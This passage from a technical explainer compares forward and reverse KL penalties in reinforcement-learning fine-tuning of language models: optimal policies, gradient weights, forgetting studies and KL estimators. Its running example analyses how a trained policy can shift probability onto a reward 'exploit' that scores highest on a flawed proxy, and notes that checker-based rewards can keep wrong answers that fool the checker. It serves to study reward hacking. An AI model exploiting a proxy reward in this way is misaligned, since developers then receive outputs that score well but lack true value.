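If the reference gives nonzero probability to at least one response with the highest reward, the sum grows without limit as $\Lambda$ falls to that reward and shrinks to zero as $\Lambda$ rises. It decreases continuously in between, so exactly one value of $\Lambda$ works for each $\beta$.

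Multiplying the optimality condition by $\pi(y)$ and adding over responses gives a useful identity:

$$\Lambda = \beta + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}}[r]$$

The ceiling $\Lambda$ equals $\beta$ plus the expected reward of the optimal policy. That expected reward itself depends on $\Lambda$, so this equation does not solve for $\Lambda$, which in general has no closed form.

A computer can find the ceiling $\Lambda$ easily, though. In *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) derive the same formula for choosing moves in a game and bound the ceiling on both sides. The ceiling is at most the highest reward plus $\beta$, and it is at least the largest value of $r(y) + \beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ because no probability can exceed one. Repeatedly halving the interval between these bounds finds $\Lambda$. In the running example at $\beta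 = 1.2$, the interval runs from 2.0012 to 3.2, and twenty halvings locate the ceiling to about one part in a million.

Grill and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by combining a neural network with a search over future moves. The network gives each move a prior probability, and these priors serve as the reference policy. At every step, the search explores the move with the highest sum of estimated value and a bonus. The bonus is proportional to the move's prior divided by its share of visits so far. Exploring a move lowers its bonus, so the search tends to equalise the sums. When the sums are equal, the visit shares satisfy the optimality condition for a policy under a forward KL penalty.

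AlphaZero's designers had arrived at the bonus by hand. The coefficient in front of it shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of simulations, so a longer search trusts its value estimates more and the prior less. Grill and colleagues replaced the visit shares with the exact solution and got better play, especially when the program could run only a few simulations per move. (They call the penalty a "reversed" KL, which is another instance of the naming problem.)

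### High-reward responses outside the reference's support

With a forward KL penalty, unlike a reverse KL penalty, the optimal policy can produce a response that has zero probability under the reference, because such a response contributes no term to the penalty.

GX-Chen and colleagues work out when the policy can produce a response that has zero reference probability. For such a response, the ratio term disappears from the optimality condition. At an optimum, no such response has a reward above $\Lambda$, and the policy can produce one only if its reward equals $\Lambda$.

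Which case applies depends on the total probability that the formula assigns inside the support when $\Lambda$ equals the best reward outside it. If the total is at least one, the true ceiling is at or above that reward, and the policy stays within the support. If the total is below one, $\Lambda$ stays at that reward and the leftover probability goes to the best outside responses. If several of them tie, any split of the leftover among them gives the same objective value. The policy never leaves the support if the reference gives positive probability to a response with the highest reward, because moving probability from outside onto that response would reduce the penalty without lowering the expected reward.

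In the running example, suppose the reference policy assigns D zero probability and D's former 0.001 goes to C. With $\Lambda = 2$, the probabilities of the other three responses sum to $\beta(0.55/1 + 0.45/2) = 0.775\beta$. When $\beta$ is below about 1.29, this sum is less than one, and D receives the rest. At $\beta = 1$, D's probability is 22.5%, whereas under reverse KL it would be zero at any $\beta$.

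Under forward KL, a very rare response behaves almost the same way as an impossible one. At $\beta = 1.2$, D has an optimal probability of 0.082 when its reference probability is one in a thousand and 0.070 when it is one in a million. Under reverse KL at $\beta = 0.8$, the same change cuts D's optimal probability from about 0.005 to about 0.000005. An exploit's rarity under the reference therefore strongly affects the reverse KL optimum but has very little effect on the forward KL optimum once $\beta$ is below a threshold.

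These figures assume a perfect optimiser, since a policy in training would first have to sample D.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

With 0/1 rewards, the problem reduces to a single unknown. Let $q$ be the reference's accuracy and $z$ the policy's accuracy. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the forward KL into three non-negative parts:

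$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi) = \mathrm{KL}\big((q, 1-q) \,\|\, (z, 1-z)\big) + q\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^+ \| \pi^+) + (1-q)\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^- \| \pi^-)$$

The first part compares the two accuracies. The other two compare how the models divide probability among correct responses ($\pi^+$) and among incorrect ones ($\pi^-$). The reward depends only on $z$, so the best policy sets the last two parts to zero by keeping the reference's proportions within each group. The same argument works for reverse KL. What remains is to choose $z$. For forward KL the answer solves $z^2 + (\beta - 1)z - \beta q = 0$, and the two directions give

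$$z_{\text{fwd}} = \frac{1 - \beta + \sqrt{(1-\beta)^2 + 4\beta q}}{2}, \qquad \frac{z_{\text{rev}}}{1 - z_{\text{rev}}} = \frac{q}{1-q}\, e^{1/\beta}.$$

The table gives the settled accuracy on a prompt where the reference is right 10% of the time.

| $\beta$ | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.316 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0.585 | 0.451 |
| 0.2 | 0.824 | 0.943 |
| 0.1 | 0.911 | 0.9996 |
| 0.04 | 0.964 | 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ (approx.) |

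Accuracy is higher under forward KL when $\beta$ is above about 0.31, and higher under reverse KL when it is below that. For small $\beta$, the ceiling $\Lambda$ is close to 1, so the share of wrong answers under forward KL is about $(1-q)\beta$, and halving $\beta$ roughly halves the errors. Under reverse KL the share is about $\frac{1-q}{q} e^{-1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.04$, one answer in 28 is wrong under forward KL, compared with one in eight billion under reverse KL.

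**The correctness gap.** The paper proves that, whenever the reference is imperfect, the optimal accuracy under either forward or reverse KL is above the reference's accuracy $q$ and strictly below 1. It also proves that the optimal accuracy rises towards 1 as $\beta$ goes to zero and falls back to $q$ as $\beta$ grows. At $\beta = 0.04$, however, the gap between the optimal accuracy and 1 is large enough to matter in practice only under forward KL.

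Its proposed remedy, correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL), penalises only $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^+ \| \pi^+)$, the change in proportions among correct responses. Moving probability from wrong answers to right ones incurs no penalty if the proportions among the right ones stay the same. For any positive $\beta$, the optimal policy has accuracy 1 and keeps the reference's proportions among correct responses. Ordinary KL penalties approach the same policy as $\beta$ goes to zero, so CoKL's advantage is that it reaches this policy without shrinking $\beta$. "Correct" here means accepted by the checker, so the method would also preserve wrong answers that fool the checker.

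On a single prompt with 0/1 rewards, switching the direction of the KL penalty is equivalent to changing $\beta$. Both optima keep the reference's proportions among correct answers and among incorrect ones, so if they have the same accuracy, they are the same policy. The two directions give different results on a dataset where some prompts are harder than others. On a prompt where the reference succeeds once in a million attempts, a perfect optimiser at $\beta = 0.1$ would reach 90% accuracy under forward KL and 2.2% under reverse KL. As the reference's success rate $q$ approaches zero, the forward KL accuracy approaches $1 - \beta$ for any $\beta$ below 1. Forward KL therefore leaves a similar error rate on easy and hard prompts, while reverse KL nearly eliminates errors on most prompts but can leave the hardest ones unsolved.

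One experiment suggests that training does not fully reach these optima. The experiment, from *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization*, used 200 possible actions, 12 of them correct for each input, and a reference trained to choose a correct action about 10% of the time. A small network trained for 1,000 steps on exact expected rewards and penalties, which removes sampling noise. At a final accuracy of about 0.96, CoKL kept the mixture of correct actions much closer to the reference's than either full KL penalty did. By the theorem, all three optima preserve that mixture perfectly, so the difference must come from the limited number of steps or from parameters shared between inputs.

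### The four responses under forward KL

The running example has three levels of reward, so the direction of the penalty changes the policy itself. The formula gives these optima:

| $\beta$ | A | B | C | D | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.449 | 0.001 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.060 | 0.337 | 0.003 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 1.38 | 0.628 | 0.063 | 0.295 | 0.014 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
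| 1.2 | 0.591 | 0.059 | 0.267 | 0.082 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.498 | 0.050 | 0.224 | 0.228 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0.112 | 0.613 | 1.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.923 | 1.90 | 0.05 |

Under forward KL, the true value peaks at 0.69, near $\beta = 1.38$, compared with 0.93 under reverse KL. Once $\beta$ falls to 1, the forward KL optimum is no better than the untrained reference.

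The fairer way to compare the two penalties is to match their proxy rewards, which a developer can observe. Matching $\beta$ would be misleading because the penalties measure different things. Reverse KL at $\beta = 0.8$ gives a proxy reward of 0.82 and a true value of 0.81, with 0.005 of the probability on the exploit. Forward KL at $\beta = 1.2$ gives almost the same proxy reward, 0.81, but a true value of only 0.65, with 0.08 of the probability on the exploit.

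Zhang and Ba explain why by asking which rewards would make a reverse KL penalty produce the forward KL optimum. Equating the two formulas gives

$$\tilde r(y) = -\beta \log\big(\Lambda - r(y)\big) + \text{constant}.$$

This function is increasing and strictly convex, so it preserves the ranking of responses but widens the gaps between the highest rewards. In the example at $\beta = 1.2$, the ceiling is about 2.015, and the function maps rewards of 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 0.82 and 5.91. The step from a bad answer to a good one shrinks slightly, while the step from a good answer to the exploit grows fivefold. Forward KL multiplies the odds of A over C by about 2 and the odds of D over A by about 69. Reverse KL at $\beta = 0.8$ multiplies both by 3.5.

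Conversely, a developer who wants the reverse KL optimum from a forward KL penalty would have to compress high rewards with a concave function. No single conversion works for every prompt in either direction, because $\Lambda$ depends on the prompt's rewards and reference probabilities as well as on $\beta$.

The result in the example depends on the exploit, D, having the highest score. If D scored 1, all rewards would be 0 or 1, and the two penalties would produce identical policies at equal proxy reward. If D scored 0.5, the result would be the opposite. At a proxy reward of about 0.81, reverse KL would multiply D's odds against C by 1.87 and forward KL by only 1.55, because forward KL stretches rewards convexly and leaves middling ones further behind the top. If D's score of 2 were accurate, the true value would equal the proxy reward, and neither policy would have an advantage. Forward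 KL favours whatever scores highest, which is harmful when the proxy fails at the top of the reward scale.

Making the exploit a thousand times rarer would raise the best achievable true value only from 0.69 to 0.71, a much smaller gain than under reverse KL.

When $\beta$ is very small, forward KL does have an advantage, because the other responses lose probability more slowly as $\beta$ falls. At $\beta = 0.05$, the honest answers A and B together keep nearly 3% of the probability under forward KL and about one millionth under reverse KL. Neither policy would be usable, but the forward KL policy could still produce an honest answer within a few dozen samples.

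### Other divergences

Both KL directions belong to a larger family, the f-divergences. Each member comes from a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$:

$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

The same Lagrangian argument sets $r(y) - \beta f'(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ to a constant $\lambda$. Solving for the policy gives

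$$\pi^*_f(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; (f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where normalisation again fixes $\lambda$. The choice of $f$ thus amounts to a choice of how reward turns into a multiplier on the reference probability. Zhang and Ba tabulate several cases, including these four, with $s = (r(y) - \lambda)/\beta$:

| Penalty | $f(t)$ | Multiplier on $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ |
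|---|---|---|
| Pearson chi-squared | $(t-1)^2$ | $1 + s/2$ |
| Reverse KL | $t \log t - t + 1$ | $e^s$ |
| Squared Hellinger | $(\sqrt{t} - 1)^2$ | $1/(1-s)^2$ |
| Forward KL | $-\log t + t - 1$ | $1/(1-s)$ |

For forward KL, $\Lambda$ equals $\lambda + \beta$. The Hellinger case also appears in tree search. Grill and colleagues show that UCT, an older rule for choosing moves, approximately solves a problem with a Hellinger penalty once a prior is added to the rule.

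The multipliers for Hellinger and forward KL become infinite at a finite reward, $s = 1$. A penalty with this property allows the trained policy to place probability on responses outside the reference's support. The multipliers for reverse KL and chi-squared are finite at every finite reward, so a response with zero reference probability stays at zero.

Under chi-squared the multiplier grows only in a straight line. The formula in the table holds where it is positive, and responses for which it would be negative get zero probability. As long as no response hits that floor, $\lambda$ is simply the reference's average reward $\bar r$, and the optimum has a closed form:

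$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(1 + \frac{r(y) - \bar r}{2\beta}\right)$$

In the running example, $\bar r = 0.552$ and the formula holds down to $\beta = 0.276$. Below that, the optimum gives the bad answer C zero probability, whereas both KL penalties keep its probability above zero at any positive $\beta$. A $\beta$ of about 0.48 gives a proxy reward of 0.81, and the exploit then has a probability of 0.0025, half its probability under reverse KL at the same proxy reward.

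The difference is larger with weaker penalties. Close to the reference, chi-squared rises twice as fast as KL, so a chi-squared coefficient of 0.05 is comparable to a KL coefficient of 0.1. At that strength, the optimal policy under the chi-squared penalty has a true value of 0.99 and produces the exploit about 1% of the time, compared with over 90% under either KL penalty.

The same slow growth holds back rare responses that deserve their reward. On the prompt where the reference succeeds once in a million attempts, the chi-squared optimum at $\beta = 0.05$ succeeds eleven times in a million. At $\beta = 0.1$, the reverse KL optimum succeeds 2.2% of the time and the forward KL optimum 90%. A penalty that depends only on reward and reference probability has the same effect on a rare exploit as on an equally rare insight with the same reward.

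## How the two penalties push during training

Training takes many small steps towards an optimum, each based on a limited batch of samples. Reverse KL pushes hardest against responses that have become far more common than they are under the reference, while forward KL pushes hardest in favour of responses that the policy has nearly stopped producing.

### The two gradients

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* starts from a general rule for differentiating an average over the policy's own samples:

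$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[f(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y) + \nabla_\theta f(y)\big]$$

The first term accounts for the change in which responses the policy produces, and the second for the change in $f$ itself. For reverse KL, $f$ is $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the second term is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$. Its average is zero because probabilities always add up to one. That leaves

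$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)\right].$$

The gradient of forward KL is $-\nabla_\theta \log \pi$ averaged over samples from the reference. Multiplying each term by $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ turns this into an average over samples from the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)\right]$$

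The two gradients differ only in the weight on each sample. Training moves against the gradient of a penalty, so a negative weight makes a response more likely and a positive weight makes it less likely. The last column of the table adds 1 to each forward weight so that the weight is zero where the two policies agree. Adding the same constant to every weight doesn't change the average gradient.

| $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Reverse KL weight | Forward KL weight | Forward KL weight plus 1 |
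|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −100 | −99 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −2 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 4.61 | −0.01 | 0.99 |

Under reverse KL, a hundredfold increase and a hundredfold decrease in a response's probability relative to the reference get weights of equal size. Under forward KL, the size of the weight grows without limit as a response's probability falls toward zero, while the shifted weight on a response that has become more likely than under the reference never exceeds 1.

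The weights apply to samples, and a policy rarely samples a response it has nearly abandoned. To find the total push, suppose each response has its own logit, the adjustable score that a softmax turns into a probability. The derivative of the penalty with respect to the logit of $y$ is then

$$\text{reverse: } \pi(y)\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right], \qquad \text{forward: } \pi(y) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

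Suppose the policy in the running example has cut the probability of the rare good answer B from 0.05 to 0.0005 and moved the difference to A. Ignoring the factor $\beta$, the gradient of forward KL pushes B's logit up by 0.0495, while that of reverse KL pushes it up by only 0.0023. As B's probability approaches zero, the forward KL push approaches 0.05 and the reverse KL push approaches zero.

Suppose instead that the probability of the exploit D has grown from 0.001 to 0.1 at A's expense. Reverse KL pushes it down with a force of 0.42 and forward KL with 0.10. If D's reference probability had been one in a million, the reverse push would have been about 1.05 and the forward push still 0.10. This is why an exploit's rarity under the reference policy affects the reverse KL optimum much more than the forward KL optimum.

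### What sampling does to each gradient

About 97% of 64-response batches from the policy that has nearly dropped B contain no B. In those batches, forward KL gives no direct signal to restore B. When B does appear, its weight is −100. The average over many batches is correct, but individual updates are very noisy.

The variance of the forward weight over policy samples is $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^2/\pi(y) - 1$, which grows without limit as the policy's probability for a response approaches zero. In this example it is 4.9, nearly all due to B. The variance of the reverse weight is only 0.013. The logarithm in the reverse weight grows too slowly to cause the same problem, although the low variance also partly reflects how weakly reverse KL pushes on B.

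The gap between the two weights grows with response length, because log-ratios add up over tokens while ratios multiply. If the log-probability of each token in a 500-token response has fallen by 0.02 nats on average, the reverse weight is −10 and the forward weight is about −22,000.

Sampling from the reference instead removes this problem. Every sample then has a weight of −1, and about 96% of batches of 64 contain B. The cost is that someone has to generate or store the reference's responses. Reweighting policy samples also fails completely if the policy gives a response zero probability, because no number of samples will contain it. (Training code often uses per-token estimators whose gradients differ from both formulas.)

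### When the reference has almost no variance

The reverse KL gradient can also become too large. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied this in simulated robots, whose actions are continuous. Their reference was a Gaussian distribution over actions, fitted to expert demonstrations. If the policy and the reference have means $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ and variances $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$, the derivatives with respect to the policy's mean are

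$$\text{reverse: } \frac{\mu - \mu_0}{\sigma_0^2}, \qquad \text{forward: } \frac{\mu - \mu_0}{\sigma^2}.$$

When the means are 0.3 apart, the reverse derivative is 30 if the reference variance is 0.01 and 300 if it is 0.001. The forward derivative depends on the policy's variance instead, so narrowing the reference does not increase it.

To isolate the effect, Rudner and colleagues fixed the reference's mean at that of a policy with 60% of optimal performance and varied only its variance, from 0.01 down to 0.001. As the variance fell, the penalty and the gradients grew sharply, and learning slowed or collapsed. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

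Ordinary fitting can produce such a reference. Neural networks trained to match the demonstrations became most confident in situations far from any demonstration, where their predicted actions were also poor. Setting a minimum variance of about 0.01 did not solve the problem, because the penalty still pulled the policy towards bad actions in unfamiliar situations. Rudner and colleagues had more success with a Gaussian process, a model whose variance grows with distance from its data. On a door-opening task, the Gaussian process led to nearly 100% success, compared with at most 20% for neural-network variances paired with the same mean.

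The explosion should be milder in language models. Under a Gaussian, log-probability falls with the squared distance from the mean divided by the variance. The reverse weight on a token grows only with the logarithm of its rarity under the reference. If the policy always produces a token that the reference produces once in a million times, the weight is 13.8. Still, a reference language model that is confidently wrong on unfamiliar text would also pull the policy towards its mistakes.

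### Mode-seeking and mass-covering

A mode is a peak of a distribution. In the standard account, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives, fitting a target with reverse KL is mode-seeking and can neglect some of its peaks, while fitting with forward KL is mass-covering, or "zero-avoiding". (*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms* confusingly calls forward KL "zero-forcing", a term that usually describes reverse KL.)

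The textbook example fits one Gaussian to an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at −3 and 3, each with variance 1. Minimising forward KL matches the mixture's overall mean and variance, which gives a Gaussian centred at 0 with variance 10. Its density is highest midway between the two peaks, where it is about 28 times the target's density. Minimising reverse KL gives a Gaussian centred almost exactly on one peak, with very little mass near the other, and leaves a divergence of about $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats.

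A single Gaussian has only one peak, so it fits the two-peaked target poorly under either direction of KL. If the model can have two peaks with adjustable weights, both divergences reach zero when it matches the target. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this by replacing the Gaussian with a categorical distribution, which sets the probability of each outcome separately, and either direction of KL recovers both peaks.

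On a single prompt, a language model is much closer to the categorical distribution than to the Gaussian, so the old intuition is not enough to predict which answers a fully trained policy will keep. It is still somewhat useful when shared parameters or early stopping prevent the policy from reaching its target.

### A forward penalty has no fixed target

Under a reverse KL penalty, every exact gradient step on the penalised reward is also a step towards the fixed target $\pi^*$. GX-Chen and colleagues proved that a forward KL penalty has no fixed target of its own, and the weights show why.

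For a candidate target $h$, the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(h \| \pi)$ has weight $-h/\pi$, while the gradient of the negative penalised reward has weight $-r - \beta\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. Subtracting the average reward, which changes nothing on average, and matching the two gives

$$h(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\big)}{\beta}.$$

Because $\pi$ appears on the right-hand side, the target changes with the policy. When $\beta$ is small, some entries of $h$ can be negative, and then $h$ isn't a probability distribution.

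In the running example at $\beta = 1$, the momentary target at the start of training gives the exploit D a probability of 0.24%, so a developer who inspected the early updates would see almost no pull towards it. As D becomes more common, its above-average reward counts for more, and the target rises until the policy and the target both settle at a probability of about 23% for D. There $\pi = h$, and rearranging that equation gives the forward KL optimum from the previous section.

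### Two choices of direction

"Forward" and "reverse" can describe either the penalty toward the reference or the loss toward a target. The penalty helps determine which policy is best, and the loss determines how training changes a policy that has not yet reached it.

The KL penalty and the loss used to train the model toward $\pi^*$ can vary independently. Someone could keep the reverse KL penalty, and therefore the same $\pi^*$, but train the model to imitate samples from $\pi^*$. That is supervised fine-tuning with a forward KL loss, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning has a reverse KL loss. Sampling from $\pi^*$ exactly is usually impractical, but GX-Chen and colleagues interpret methods such as STaR and RAFT as approximations of this approach, since they generate responses and imitate the high-scoring ones.

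The weights in the first table also apply to the loss, with $\pi^*$ in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A forward loss therefore pushes hard on responses that are likely under the target but unlikely under the policy, wherever the target came from. If a useful response has almost no probability under the target, a forward loss will not preserve it.

### Forgetting as a test case

Fine-tuning on a new task can damage abilities that a model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Experiments mostly find that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. The textbook intuition suggests the opposite, since SFT has a mass-covering loss and reinforcement learning has a mode-seeking one.

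In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task and measured the average loss of accuracy on others. The SFT models imitated correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, while the reinforcement learning models were trained with GRPO. The table gives changes in percentage points, and a negative loss means average accuracy on the other tasks improved.

| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
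|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The KL penalty does not explain the gap. GRPO had similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting with $\beta = 0.05$ and without a penalty, except when Llama models trained on instruction following. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, also found that reinforcement learning forgot less, and they used no explicit KL penalty.

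Chen and colleagues tried to explain the result with the Gaussian example. They started with a policy that covered an "old" peak and trained it towards a "new" one. When the policy was a single Gaussian, by the time it had learned the new peak it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. When the policy had two peaks, it lost less under reverse KL, which moved the spare peak and left the old one largely intact, than under forward KL, where it lost 0.12.

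*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses a model with one old and one new component. It proves that forward KL training on new data alone drives the old component's share to zero, while the reverse KL objective is lowest when the model keeps the desired share. But the forward KL target contains only new data, while the reverse KL target is a mixture that already includes the old behaviour. The paper also shows that if old data makes up 20% of the training set, forward KL keeps the old component's share at 20%. And a reverse KL loss aimed only at the new data would also be lowest with no old component. The theorem is therefore better evidence that the target matters than that the direction of the KL does.

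**The distance to the target.** Shenfeld and colleagues tested this more directly by training a small network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many different labelings could reach perfect accuracy. They measured forgetting on a separate task, recognising clothes.

SFT on an arbitrary correct labeling forgot more than reinforcement learning did, but SFT on the correct labeling with the smallest KL from the starting model forgot less. Both SFT runs used forward KL as the loss, so the difference between them came from the target labeling. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off.

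In one study, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi)$, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. A quadratic curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small network and 71% in language models. Reverse KL did almost as well in the small network, at 93%, so these results are weak evidence for preferring one direction. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%.

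This suggests why even correct demonstrations can be harmful. SFT raises the probability of a demonstrated answer however unlikely it was before, as *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) points out for robot models. Demonstrations also have a style, and *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple linear classifier that fitting style preferences can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. Reinforcement learning with a correctness reward does not train the model to copy a particular style.

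Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with 0/1 rewards and under certain conditions, policy gradient training reaches the perfectly accurate policy closest to its starting point in reverse KL. The result assumes an idealised form of training that alternates between full projections. Ordinary gradient steps do not follow that path exactly. Li and colleagues showed in their multiplication experiments that these steps can change the mixture of equally rewarded answers.

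An experiment by Chen and colleagues poses problems for the distance account. They tried SFT on correct answers sampled from the starting model. In the limit of unlimited data, the target is the reference filtered for correctness, which is the closest perfectly accurate distribution to the reference. On that account, SFT should have forgotten very little, but it forgot much more than GRPO at similar gains. One plausible explanation is that repeated training on a finite set of answers pulls the model towards those answers instead of the distribution they came from. A lower learning rate reduced both the forgetting and the gain. Generating new answers from the current model at the start of each epoch (a pass through the training prompts) removed most of the forgetting, even though training still used an SFT loss.

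Fresh samples therefore seem to matter in practice, whether or not the algorithm is formally reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four algorithms and reached a similar conclusion. The two that trained on the current policy's samples forgot less, and it made little difference whether an algorithm also learned from wrong answers.

Chen and colleagues report that KL from the starting model did not always predict forgetting in their experiments. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than an SFT model despite having a larger KL from the original model. Their result is limited as counterevidence because they studied one 3-billion-parameter model, started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, and measured KL on the old tasks. The relationship that Shenfeld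 and colleagues found uses KL measured on prompts from the new task.

**Forgetting within reinforcement learning.** Training on the current policy's samples does not prevent all forgetting. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) tracked how far each prompt's success rate fell below its best so far. Measured at each prompt's best, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on maths with GRPO and no KL penalty gained 28.2 points, but it had lost 17.5 of them by the end of training.

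To find out why, they saved the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and used them for SFT. Training on these answers in their original order caused more forgetting than training on them in random order, in all six combinations of model and task. The data and the loss were identical, so neither the direction of KL nor the choice of answers can explain the difference. As a policy changes during reinforcement learning, so do the prompts that give it a learning signal and the answers it trains on.

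A reverse KL penalty helped only partly. It pulls the model towards its starting point, so it doesn't specifically protect skills learned during training. Mixing past successes into training worked better. In the Qwen experiment, this replay cut the loss in accuracy from 17.5 points to 4.5 and raised final accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%, although the model's peak gain was smaller.

Replay adds a forward KL loss towards stored successes, and the gradient formulas explain why this can help. The samples come from storage, so the push to restore an answer does not fade when the policy stops producing it. In Shen and colleagues' experiments on puzzles that replace digits with letters, ordinary training stalled at 31.8% accuracy once the model no longer found correct answers on the prompts it had forgotten, while training with replay reached 58.6%.

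## What the code optimises: estimators of the KL term

Training code estimates the KL divergence between two language models from sampled responses, because computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible response. An estimate can be right on average and still push the policy in the wrong direction. One natural way to code a reverse KL penalty applies no penalty, and another, which GRPO made popular, has the gradient of a forward KL.

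### Three estimators of one number

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that became the standard reference, compared three ways to estimate the reverse KL from the policy's own samples. With $u(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, they are

$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u.$$

The first estimator, k1, is the log-ratio from the definition of reverse KL, so its average is exactly the divergence. But single values of k1 vary widely, and many are negative, although the divergence never is. The second, k2, squares the log-ratio, which prevents negative values but makes the average slightly biased.

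The third estimator, k3, adds a control variate, $u - 1$, to k1. Since $u$ averages 1 over the policy's samples, the added term averages zero and leaves the mean unchanged. It also cancels much of the noise. Because $\log u$ never exceeds $u - 1$, k3 is never negative.

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions with variance 1. With means 0.1 apart, the true KL is 0.005. The standard deviation of a single k1 value was 20 times the true KL, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. The bias of k2 was 0.2%. With means 1 apart, the bias of k2 rose to 25%, and k3 had the lowest standard deviation. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better.

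*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) disputes this, because k3 can have very large or even infinite variance when the two distributions differ in their tails. In the earlier example, where the policy has cut the probability of the rare good answer B from 0.05 to 0.0005, the true reverse KL is 0.050. The standard deviation is 0.11 for k1 but 2.1 for k3, because k3 is 94 whenever B is sampled.

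The points above concern the value of the KL, which developers plot to see how far the policy has moved, but training depends on the gradient.

### In the reward or in the loss

Code can subtract $\beta k$, where $k$ is the KL estimate, from the reward with no gradient flowing through it, or add $\beta k$ to the loss and differentiate it by automatic differentiation. Early RLHF systems put k1 in the reward and trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm GRPO is based on. GRPO puts k3 in the loss.

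Whether $k$ goes in the reward or the loss matters because the gradient of its average over the policy's own samples has two terms, $k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)$ and $\nabla_\theta k$. Putting $k$ in the reward produces only the first term. Putting it in the loss produces only the second, because automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed and omits the parameters' effect on which responses the policy produces. If $k$ is an unbiased estimator, its average equals the KL, so the two terms together give the correct gradient, but either term alone may not.

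The table gives each version's weight on $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$, with a whole response treated as one action. As before, a positive weight makes a response less likely.

| Estimator and place | Weight | Weight at $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} = 0.01$ | Weight at $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} = 100$ | Expected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | $-\log u$ | −4.61 | 4.61 | Reverse KL |
| k1 in loss | $1$ | 1 | 1 | Zero |
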